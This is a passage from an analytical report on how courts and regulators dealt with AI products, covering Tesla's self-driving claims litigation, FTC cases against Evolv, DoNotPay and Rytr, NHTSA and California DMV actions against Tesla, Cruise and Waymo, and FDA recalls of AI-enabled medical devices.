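At this stage, Lin rejected one of LoSavio's two claims, the one about Musk's promise that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. Musk had made the promise only four times, at a press conference and on Twitter, and his 2017 tweet drew about 300 reactions. Although Musk had more than 200 million followers, Lin saw no proof that nearly every buyer had come across the promise.

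She thought the hardware claim was different because of how Tesla sells cars. Tesla has no independent dealers and buys no traditional advertising, so it relies on its website to market its cars. The claim appeared on the Autopilot page, which was typically the only written description of the features that Tesla offered. Lin inferred that almost everyone spending thousands of dollars on FSD would have read that page.

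Tesla produced web traffic data to show otherwise. In December 2019, more than 11 million people visited its site, but only about 14,000 opened the Autopilot page. Lin responded that most visitors were not there to buy FSD, so the figures did not show what share of FSD buyers had seen the page. The data also had gaps and left out other pages that carried the claim.

Tesla got permission to appeal before trial, and Lin paused the case in January 2026, according to *Tesla ‘Self-Driving’ Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's. On 16 October the Ninth Circuit threw out all three classes. The three judges held that the plaintiffs could not show every class member had been exposed to the claim, and that too many individual questions remained about what buyers had seen, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions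 Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

The judges did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case is still open. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the panel "did not fully appreciate the unique circumstances". They have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for classes in advertising cases, as Law360 reported in *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

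Lin's inference seems reasonable for a cautious buyer, but someone could have ordered FSD after a test drive or on a friend's recommendation without opening the Autopilot page. Evidence matching purchases to page visits would have come closer to settling the question, but her order cites none.

Plaintiffs do better when the claim is part of the product or the purchase. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld a class over the labelling of a Johnson & Johnson product and confirmed that courts can sometimes infer reliance for a whole class, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Class Certification Based on Unexecuted Damages Model* (2025). The Ninth Circuit also upheld a damages class of advertisers in *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), over "Potential Reach", Meta's estimate of how many people an advertisement could reach. Meta displayed the figure in the tool advertisers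 used to buy space.

Elsewhere, even a label may not be enough to certify a class. The Eighth Circuit, which covers several midwestern states, rejected a class of Folgers coffee buyers who complained about how many cups a canister makes. Gibson Dunn's *Class Actions 2025 Fourth Quarter Update* (2026) concludes that uniform packaging often won't satisfy predominance, because buyers may have read the words differently or not been harmed by them. The firm represented the owner of Folgers in that appeal.

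A company selling AI software risks a class action on behalf of every subscriber if it shows a false accuracy figure on the sign-up screen. If its chief executive instead spreads the figure through interviews and social media posts, each subscriber may have to sue alone, which gives the company an incentive to keep exaggerated claims off the sign-up screen. Every FSD buyer presumably saw the name "Full Self-Driving", but the claims that survived in LoSavio's case concerned the hardware statement and the cross-country promise.

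Business groups think courts should be strict about certifying classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla's appeal and warned that Lin's approach would raise the cost of "overbroad and meritless class proceedings". Companies do face pressure to settle once a judge certifies a large class, whatever the merits. But Lin found that no FSD buyer had a significant interest in suing alone, because the sums were small and litigation is expensive. If the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands, most of these buyers will probably never get a decision on whether Tesla misled them.

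### How arbitration shrinks a class

Arbitration agreements had excluded many FSD buyers from the case before the appeal began. Since 2017, Tesla's sales terms have included such an agreement, under which the buyer takes disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. These agreements usually require each customer to proceed alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law protects such terms even where a state would refuse to enforce them.

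Lin therefore certified two damages classes. The first covered California buyers who had paid for FSD between 20 October 2016 and 19 May 2017, before the arbitration agreement applied. The second covered later buyers, up to 31 July 2024, who had opted out of arbitration. Lin excluded people with no connection to California. Lin also excluded those who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the hardware claim mattered to people buying parking and motorway features. The classes still included thousands of people.

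Courts do not always enforce arbitration agreements. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce one in the website terms of the skincare company Musely because the site had not given customers adequate notice, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musely Loses Bid to Arbitrate Consumer’s Website-Wiretap Suit* (2025). A carmaker also failed to force buyers who complained about headrests into arbitration, according to Mealey's, in *9th Circuit Issues Mandate After Denying Stay Pending Carmaker’s Petition For Cert* (2026). Tesla is better placed than most carmakers to compel arbitration because it sells directly to drivers, who sign its contract. A manufacturer that sells through dealers often has to argue that it can enforce the dealer's arbitration agreement.

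### An order for people who might buy again

For Lin's third class, LoSavio sought a court order rather than money. The order would have stopped Tesla from claiming that its cars had full self-driving hardware until they could drive themselves. This was the only part of the suit that could have removed anything from the market, and it would have removed only that claim.

Under Ninth Circuit law, a buyer who already knows that a claim is false can still seek a court order against it if the buyer would like to purchase the product again but can't trust the advertising. LoSavio said this was his position. Lin limited the class to people who had said the same, since an order would not help anyone who had given up on FSD.

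Tesla had already taken the claim off its website, but Lin thought an order could still be useful because the company had not shown that it or Musk would never repeat the claim. The October ruling ended this class too. The Ninth Circuit had also vacated the advertisers' injunction class in the Meta case, while leaving their damages class in place. The advertisers could still seek compensation together, but they had no certified class to seek a change in Meta's conduct.

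### California's case over the names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made a similar complaint about Tesla's marketing and did not have to prove which buyers had seen the marketing. It was also not bound by an arbitration agreement, because it was not a Tesla customer.

Tesla asked for the case to be dismissed in June 2024. Its lawyers argued that the company had repeatedly told drivers to supervise the system, and that "capability" meant what the cars would do after future software updates, not what they could do at the time. Administrative Law Judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case before the DMV had presented its evidence, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Tesla's defence failed at the hearing a year later.

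By the time of the DMV's decision, Tesla had renamed the system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", so it only had to stop using the name "Autopilot". It did so within the 60 days the DMV allowed and kept its dealer licence. Tesla paid no fine, and sales in its largest American market continued without interruption.

Electrek was sceptical of Tesla's motive for ending Autopilot as a separate feature, since the change pushed owners towards paying for FSD. Around the same time, Tesla replaced FSD's one-time price of $8,000 with a subscription of $99 a month. A disappointed customer can now cancel after a month, which limits the loss but also leaves less to recover in a lawsuit.

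In October 2026 Claims Journal reported that Tesla had dropped the "Self-Driving" branding in Europe to satisfy regulators there.

### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading claims across the United States, but it does not license companies, so it has no licence to suspend. Most of its cases over AI claims end in a settlement, in which the company accepts an order without admitting the allegations.

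Evolv Technologies sells security scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. It advertised that the scanners used AI to detect weapons and ignore harmless items, so that people could walk through without emptying their pockets. The FTC sued in November 2024, about a year after Evolv disclosed the agency's investigation. The agency alleged that in 2022 a school's scanners missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used in a stabbing. When the school made the scanners more sensitive, the false-alarm rate reached 50 percent.

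Evolv agreed not to make unsupported claims about what its scanners could detect. It also had to let some schools cancel their contracts, which usually ran for several years. It paid no penalty, and the scanners stayed on sale.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. In a settlement that the agency announced in September 2024 and made final in February 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. It may not claim that the service performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence.

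These sums are small partly because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC could not obtain refunds under the provision it had relied on for most of its federal lawsuits. The agency has other ways to recover money, but they are slower or apply to fewer cases.

The FTC has also reversed its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews from a few words. The agency alleged that the reviews contained invented details that would mislead shoppers. In December 2024, with two of the five commissioners dissenting, it barred Rytr from selling any service for writing reviews. A year later, under a new administration whose AI Action Plan called for a review of such orders, the FTC set the order aside, saying that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation.

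The Rytr order was unusual because it concerned what the software did, not how the company described it. It was also the only one of the three orders that removed a feature. The commissioners voted unanimously for the Evolv and DoNotPay cases, which rested on the older and less disputed rule that a seller must be able to support its claims.

### What changed, and when

| Case | Change to the claim or product | Money | Time taken |
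|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla buyers' class action | None ordered; Tesla removed the hardware claim while the suit was pending | None so far | More than four years, with no ruling on whether the claim was false |
| California DMV and Tesla | Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" in California marketing and added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving" | None | 27 months from accusation to compliance |
| FTC and Evolv | No unsupported claims; some schools could cancel | None | About a year from disclosure of the investigation to settlement |
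| FTC and DoNotPay | No unsupported claims of lawyer-like performance | $193,000 | Five months from announcement to final order |
| FTC and Rytr | A ban on review-writing services, which the FTC later withdrew | None | Three months to a final order, which lasted a year |

The DMV got more from Tesla than the buyers did because it had less to prove and could stop sales. It may not have been the only cause of the name changes, since Tesla was also facing the class action, injury suits and NHTSA's investigation. But the timing suggests that the DMV was behind the end of "Autopilot", a name Tesla had used for about a decade and dropped within the 60 days.

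Buyers gained little from any of these cases. The DMV's decision gave FSD owners no refund, and DoNotPay's payment was very small for a consumer settlement. Unlike Volkswagen, which bought back diesel cars after its emissions fraud, none of the companies had to take back its product. The Evolv case came closest because it let some schools cancel their contracts, but each school had to decide for itself whether to give up the scanners.

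## Recalls and permit suspensions for automated vehicles

Safety regulators can act on a car without waiting for a buyer or an injured person to sue. NHTSA, the federal regulator, oversees recalls of cars already on the road, whoever owns them. Some states also decide who may run a car with no human driver, and in California a company needs permits from the DMV. The cars usually keep driving while NHTSA investigates a possible defect, but if the DMV suspends a permit, they stop until the company satisfies the agency.

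### From a crash report to a recall

An investigation often starts with a crash report. A 2021 NHTSA standing order requires carmakers and operators to report certain crashes if driver assistance or automated driving (which needs no human watching the road) was on at the time or in the 30 seconds before. They must report the most serious crashes within five days. On 23 January 2026, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. The agency opened an investigation.

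Outsiders see only part of these reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified fatal crashes in which the system was reportedly on, but the federal records were redacted. A system can be on without causing the crash, and a reader of a redacted report often can't tell whether it did.

Cases also begin with news stories, owners' complaints and petitions, which anyone can file. In September 2026, a petitioner sent NHTSA three video links and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency opened a file on about 1,000 cars to decide whether to investigate, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

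NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation when it sees a possible defect. It opened one in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car in Georgia had driven past a stopped school bus while children were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, investigators thought similar incidents had very likely occurred (NHTSA, 2025). In December they sent Waymo a formal list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025), to find out how widespread the problem was.

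Manufacturers can get extra time to answer a regulator's questions. In a separate investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, Tesla's reply was due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA gave it until 9 March to hand over the crash data and video (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026).

The agency next does an engineering analysis, running deeper tests and comparing the product with other makers' products. This typically takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The agency then either closes the case or asks the maker for a recall, although many makers file one earlier to end the investigation.

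Once a maker decides that its product has a safety defect, it has five working days to notify NHTSA. Its filing describes the defect, the number of cars, how the company learned of the problem, and the remedy. The maker designs the remedy, and NHTSA does not have to approve it first. If crashes or violations continue, the agency can open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

### Why most recalls are voluntary

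In a "voluntary" recall, the maker, not NHTSA, formally decides that a defect exists, and the maker must then repair it. NHTSA can also make that decision itself and order a recall, but it must first publish an initial decision and hold a public meeting. If the maker still refuses, the case goes to court.

The government has reason to avoid suing to force a recall. In 1983 it sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million cars whose rear brakes, it said, tended to lock, and it lost in 1987. The process can be slow even before a case reaches court. In April 2023 NHTSA asked ARC Automotive to recall about 67 million airbag inflators that could rupture, and ARC refused. That September the agency issued an initial decision covering about 52 million inflators, and it was still taking comments on a revised version in the second half of 2024.

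Fines give the agency more leverage. It can impose about $28,000 per violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. In November 2024 Ford agreed to a penalty of up to $165 million over slow recalls and inaccurate reports. These fines punish delay and concealment, so a maker that promptly reports a defect may pay only for the repair.

Software updates raised the question of whether a remote fix counts as a recall. In September 2021, a month after NHTSA began investigating Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes, Tesla sent its cars an update that helped them detect emergency lights, but didn't file a recall. The agency wrote to ask why, and said that a maker that uses an over-the-air update to fix a safety defect must file one. Elon Musk has called the word "recall" for such updates "anachronistic and just flat wrong". The word fits poorly, since the cars don't go back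 to a garage, but the filing creates a public record of the defect, obliges the maker to fix every affected car, and gives the agency something to check later.

### Two million Teslas

NHTSA's Autopilot investigation began in August 2021 with 11 crashes at scenes where police or fire crews were working. The agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

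The true number of crashes was probably higher. Tesla's cars mostly sent the company crash data only when an airbag or similar device had gone off, which happens in about 18 percent of the crashes that police record.

In December 2023, after several meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, though it said it did not agree with the agency's analysis. The recall's software update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. The plaintiffs' expert in *Benavides* proposed a similar lockout as one of the alternatives.

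NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened a recall query on almost the same day, because cars with the new software were still crashing and the agency's own tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In May the agency told Tesla it knew of 20 crashes involving updated cars. That figure doesn't show that the update failed, because some of the two million cars would crash with any software, and the agency did not publish crash rates from before and after the update. The opt-in is a clearer weakness, because the drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot are probably also the least likely to choose stricter controls.

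The query was still open in late 2025, and it does not appear to have led to a second recall of Autopilot's controls.

### Sun glare, fog and dust

The visibility investigation concerns FSD, which relies only on cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras and to warn the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in such conditions.

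By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes in reduced visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, including one that killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed, the software did not recognise ordinary conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla had also told the agency about problems with its internal data that, in NHTSA's view, could have led to under-reporting.

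Tesla did not report the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024. The next day, it began developing an update to the detection software. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Chakraborty (2026) reported in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* that the agency had to take this step before it could seek a recall, and that investigators were examining six more crashes. The analysis covers 3,203,754 cars, about 794,000 more than the preliminary evaluation did. An investigation doesn't restrict sales, so Tesla could keep selling cars with FSD throughout.

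The analysis still appears to be open in December 2026, and no recall has followed. If it takes the usual 18 months, it will end around September 2027, almost four years after the pedestrian's death. The traffic-violations investigation also concerns FSD, and it covered 58 incidents, such as running red lights and crossing into oncoming lanes, when Electrek reported on it in March. Tesla had already recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 because of how an earlier version of FSD behaved at intersections.

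### Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California service much faster. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

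On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown it video that ended when the car first stopped, and the agency learned of the dragging from another government body. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video the day after the crash. A law firm that Cruise hired to review the matter later found that staff had tried to play the full video but had internet trouble, and had not pointed out the dragging.

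Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, including in states where no regulator had told it to. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software responded after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

The recall fixed the fault, but Cruise had also lost the regulators' trust, and it never resumed its driverless public service. In 2024 it paid NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and settled a criminal case over one of those reports. In December 2024 General Motors (GM), which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business. GM cited the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market, so the suspension may not have been the only cause. But in the 14 months between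 the suspension and the closure, Cruise had no driverless service that could earn money or win back customers.

### Waymo's repeated fixes

Waymo has filed at least eight recalls since February 2024. They show that a company can quickly repair a fleet it owns, but that the same kind of problem can keep coming back.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school-bus case began with a software release in August 2025 that changed how its cars predicted what others on the road would do. This caused the software to sometimes classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so the repair was complete before it filed the recall on 10 December. The company knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault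 and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal school bus passes by Waymo vehicles and asked the company not to drive at pick-up and drop-off times. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to, but did not order it to stop. Waymo believed its software fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

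The violations continued. The NTSB, the federal crash investigator, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 9 November 2026, 11 months after the recall, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency noted that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete.

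Waymo followed the same pattern with construction zones on freeways. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it ran the service. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided to recall 3,871 cars, and began installing new software on 16 June. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

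Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in eleven more incidents (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Three of its cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

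On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" that persisted despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for testing and for deployment (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them, although the order covered only California. It had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

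On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned hand signals from police and other emergency workers at intersections, and Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerned closed freeway lanes. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and Waymo still had no fix at the end of November.

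Waymo's defenders can argue that restrictions like this lead to more deaths. Fortune reported in November 2026 on a Waymo analysis which found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is right, replacing its rides with human drivers would injure more people. But the analysis is the company's own, and it counts injuries, so it would leave out a car that drives at speed past road workers without hitting them. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision. The objection is also much weaker against a freeway ban, because Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

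### Speed, reach and the maker's own remedy

| Case | Tool | Time taken | What the cars could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Autopilot controls | Federal recall | 28 months from investigation to recall | Keep using Autopilot, with stricter controls |
| Tesla, FSD in poor visibility | Federal investigation | 26 months so far, no recall | Keep using FSD |
| Waymo, school buses | Federal recall | Under two months from investigation to recall | Keep driving, with new software |
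| Cruise | State permit suspension | 22 days from the crash | Not drive in California without a human at the wheel |
| Waymo, freeways | State permit restriction | 6 days from the Route 101 incident | Drive on city streets only |

California acted within days or weeks because its rules let the DMV suspend a service before hearing the company's side. The six-day figure for Waymo makes the state's response look a little faster than it was, however, because Waymo's cars had been driving into Bay Area construction zones since May.

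Permit suspensions don't apply to Tesla owners who use FSD under supervision, because California requires driverless permits only for automated driving. The DMV could threaten Tesla's dealer licence over the name "Autopilot", but it could not suspend a driverless permit to switch off the software in cars that people already owned. Regulators therefore have to rely mainly on the slower federal recall process for Tesla's software, which has millions of users. The faster state power covers fleets of a few thousand vehicles.

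Whether officials can suspend a permit also depends on the state. When Austin's schools asked Waymo to stay off the roads at certain hours, Texas had no comparable permit in force and state law kept cities from regulating driverless cars, so Waymo could refuse. Federal officials can check a car before it is widely used, but they usually do so while it is in service. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial rides in Austin in a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified them, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

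Recalls that require a visit to a dealer commonly leave a quarter or more of the cars unrepaired, because owners ignore the recall notice or have sold the car. An over-the-air update can reach nearly every car within weeks. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it doesn't need to notify anyone else.

The weak point of a recall is that the maker designs the remedy. The maker knows its software best, and NHTSA could hardly write a better patch, but the maker also wants to keep the product on sale and attractive, which favours a narrow fix. Tesla designed its own Autopilot update, and Waymo designed its own school-bus and June construction-zone software. In each case NHTSA or the DMV later stepped in over the same kind of behaviour. NHTSA can order a maker to do more if it finds a remedy inadequate, but by then the cars have been driving with that remedy for months. When a permit is suspended, the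 company has to convince the regulator before the service resumes, which seems the better order for a fault that one repair has already failed to fix.

The maker decides what an update removes. In early 2022 Tesla updated about 54,000 cars to disable a setting that let FSD roll slowly through stop signs. The Autopilot update changed the conditions for using the feature but did not remove it. Neither recall gave owners a refund or stopped Tesla from selling the software.

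An update also lasts only until the next one, and a new fault can reach every car overnight just as a repair can. In August 2025, a routine release caused Waymo's cars to drive past school buses.

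## Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA reviews most AI-enabled medical devices before they can be sold, a check that cars do not go through. A recall soon after a device reaches hospitals therefore raises doubts about that review as well as about the maker. Much as in a software recall of cars, the maker usually starts the recall and writes the fix, and the device often stays in use.

### What the FDA checks before sale

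*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list at the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 went through clearance, the route based on similarity to an older device, and 22 went through De Novo. Only two had premarket approval, the fuller review for high-risk devices, and two were exempt from clearance. About three-quarters of the devices were software alone, and most were for radiology.

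A maker can get clearance without testing the device on patients, by comparing it with an older device. The older device need not contain any AI, as Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters for *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). It can even be a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

Windecker and colleagues found that 505 of the 903 devices had a reported clinical performance study. For 218, the published documents stated that the maker had done no such study, and for the other 180 they did not mention one. Most studies with a stated design were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the software on existing records. Only 41 followed patients forward in time, and another 12 randomly assigned patients to groups.

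### How the FDA hears about malfunctions

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain malfunctions, as well as deaths and serious injuries linked to a device. Doctors and patients may report too. The FDA receives two to four million reports a year, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), and publishes redacted versions in a database called MAUDE.

Adverse event reports are a poor guide to what went wrong with a device. Many lack detail, several may describe the same event, and the FDA warns that they aren't enough on their own to assign blame. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. Only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Software may have failed in other cases too, since a nurse who sees a wrong reading may be unable to tell whether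 the sensor, the display or the algorithm produced it.

Often only the maker can find out what happened in a reported incident. There were at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event and that some of the other incidents came from problems with displaying the data. It declined to explain fully what had happened in each incident.

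### Three classes, and mostly corrections

The FDA uses "recall" for two actions, as it explains in *What is a Medical Device Recall?* A correction fixes the device where it is, for example by changing its settings, label or software, while a removal takes the device away. A maker that does either to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting.

The FDA then assigns the recall a class according to the danger. In a Class I recall, there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and in Class III harm is unlikely. (Devices themselves are classified in the opposite order, with class III the riskiest.) GAO counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, of which 88 percent were Class II and 9 percent Class I.

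Correction suits software, because the hospital can install a new version and keep the equipment. Correction can also be safer for an implant, since surgery to remove it may be more dangerous than leaving it in. In the terms used for cars, most of these recalls change a feature and do not withdraw the product. Counts of recalled devices are therefore easy to misread. Windecker and colleagues distinguish recalled devices from those "available for clinical use", but a recall alone doesn't show that hospitals stopped using the device.

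The FDA can order a recall if a device will probably cause serious harm or death. It first orders the maker to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it. After offering the maker a hearing, it can turn that order into a recall. The agency has used this power four times since Congress granted it in 1990, but not since 1992.

### Counting the recalls

Four studies have counted or analysed recalls of AI-enabled devices, and their totals look inconsistent. Windecker and colleagues found that makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 43. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 60 recalled devices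 among 950. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) counted 162 recalls among 878 devices.

| Study | Device list as of | Devices | Devices recalled | Recall entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | March 2024 | 878 | Not counted | 162 |
| Windecker and colleagues; Ren and colleagues | August 2024 | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Not counted |
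| Lee and colleagues | November 2024 | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |

Most of the difference comes from the unit of counting. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a device with an FDA recall number as one event, so a single fault could produce several events. Their 60 devices averaged three events each. Chen and colleagues also counted recalls rather than devices, and they left out devices that came through De Novo or premarket approval. The gap between 43 and 60 devices is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues used a longer list that ran three months later, but their own method of matching devices to the recall database probably matters more.

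Chen and colleagues sorted the recalls by cause. Software design accounted for 42 percent of them, compared with 7 percent of recalls of other cleared devices and 32 percent of recalls of software-related devices in general. Makers were still investigating another 23 percent of the AI recalls. The causes come mainly from the makers' own analysis, and "software design" can mean a flaw in ordinary code, such as a display error, or in the trained model. Lee and colleagues grouped recalls by effect and found that 109 of the 182 involved diagnostic or measurement errors.

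They also found that 43 percent of recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for cleared devices generally. This comparison covers only the timing of recalls, and it exaggerates the difference because many AI-enabled devices are new and their later recalls haven't happened yet. Recalls still peak early under a method that allows for short follow-up. About 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in their first year, and about 3.1 percent more had one over the next two years combined.

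### Does thin evidence lead to recalls?

According to Ren and colleagues, makers recalled 2.6 percent of the devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8 percent of those without one, and 7.2 percent of those whose documents had no information on whether a study was done. These raw figures suggest that devices without clinical studies fail more often, which would be a reason to require studies before sale.

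Lee and colleagues tested the link with a regression that adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls and nearly 99 percent of the recalled units.

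The analysis did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, even though makers had recalled 12.1 percent of the devices that combined software with equipment and only 2.1 percent of those that were software alone. A scanner can fail in ways that a program cannot. If makers of scanners also publish fewer clinical studies, devices without published studies would be recalled more often even if the studies did not prevent recalls.

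Ren and colleagues included hardware among more than 30 factors in a model of the time to recall. Combining software with equipment multiplied the hazard of recall (the rate at which recalls occur at any given time) by about 4.5. The effect of missing study information shrank to a factor of 1.39, with a 95 percent interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect. For a typical radiology device combining software and equipment, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7 percent with a clinical study and 4.9 percent without one, but the ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely. Part of the shrinkage comes from the method, which pulls weak effects towards zero. The data include only 43 recalls, too few to tell whether clinical studies have a modest benefit or none.

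Ren and colleagues also searched for problem reports in MAUDE and for safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources and 2.7 percent of those that appeared in neither. These figures do not show that reports and notices give early warning of recalls, because the study recorded only whether a report or notice existed by August 2024, not whether it came before the recall. A European safety notice announces a manufacturer's corrective action, so it may describe the same fault as the American recall.

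Lee and colleagues suggest that the figures for public companies may reflect pressure from investors to launch faster, and they call for more research. But the figures may also arise because a company that sells more units has more customers who might notice a fault, and a large company may have more staff to handle complaints. A recall requires both a fault and somebody willing to act on it, so a maker with no recalls may have a sound product or may not be looking for faults.

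### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then a Johnson & Johnson company, announced that it had added machine learning to the software to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points. The device had been on the market for about three years before that, with reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters counted at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards, with at least 10 people injured by November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments.

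None of these reports is confirmed, and the comparison doesn't account for how often the system was used. More surgeons may have used it after 2021, and the later period is longer. The reports also don't establish that the new software caused the surgical injuries.

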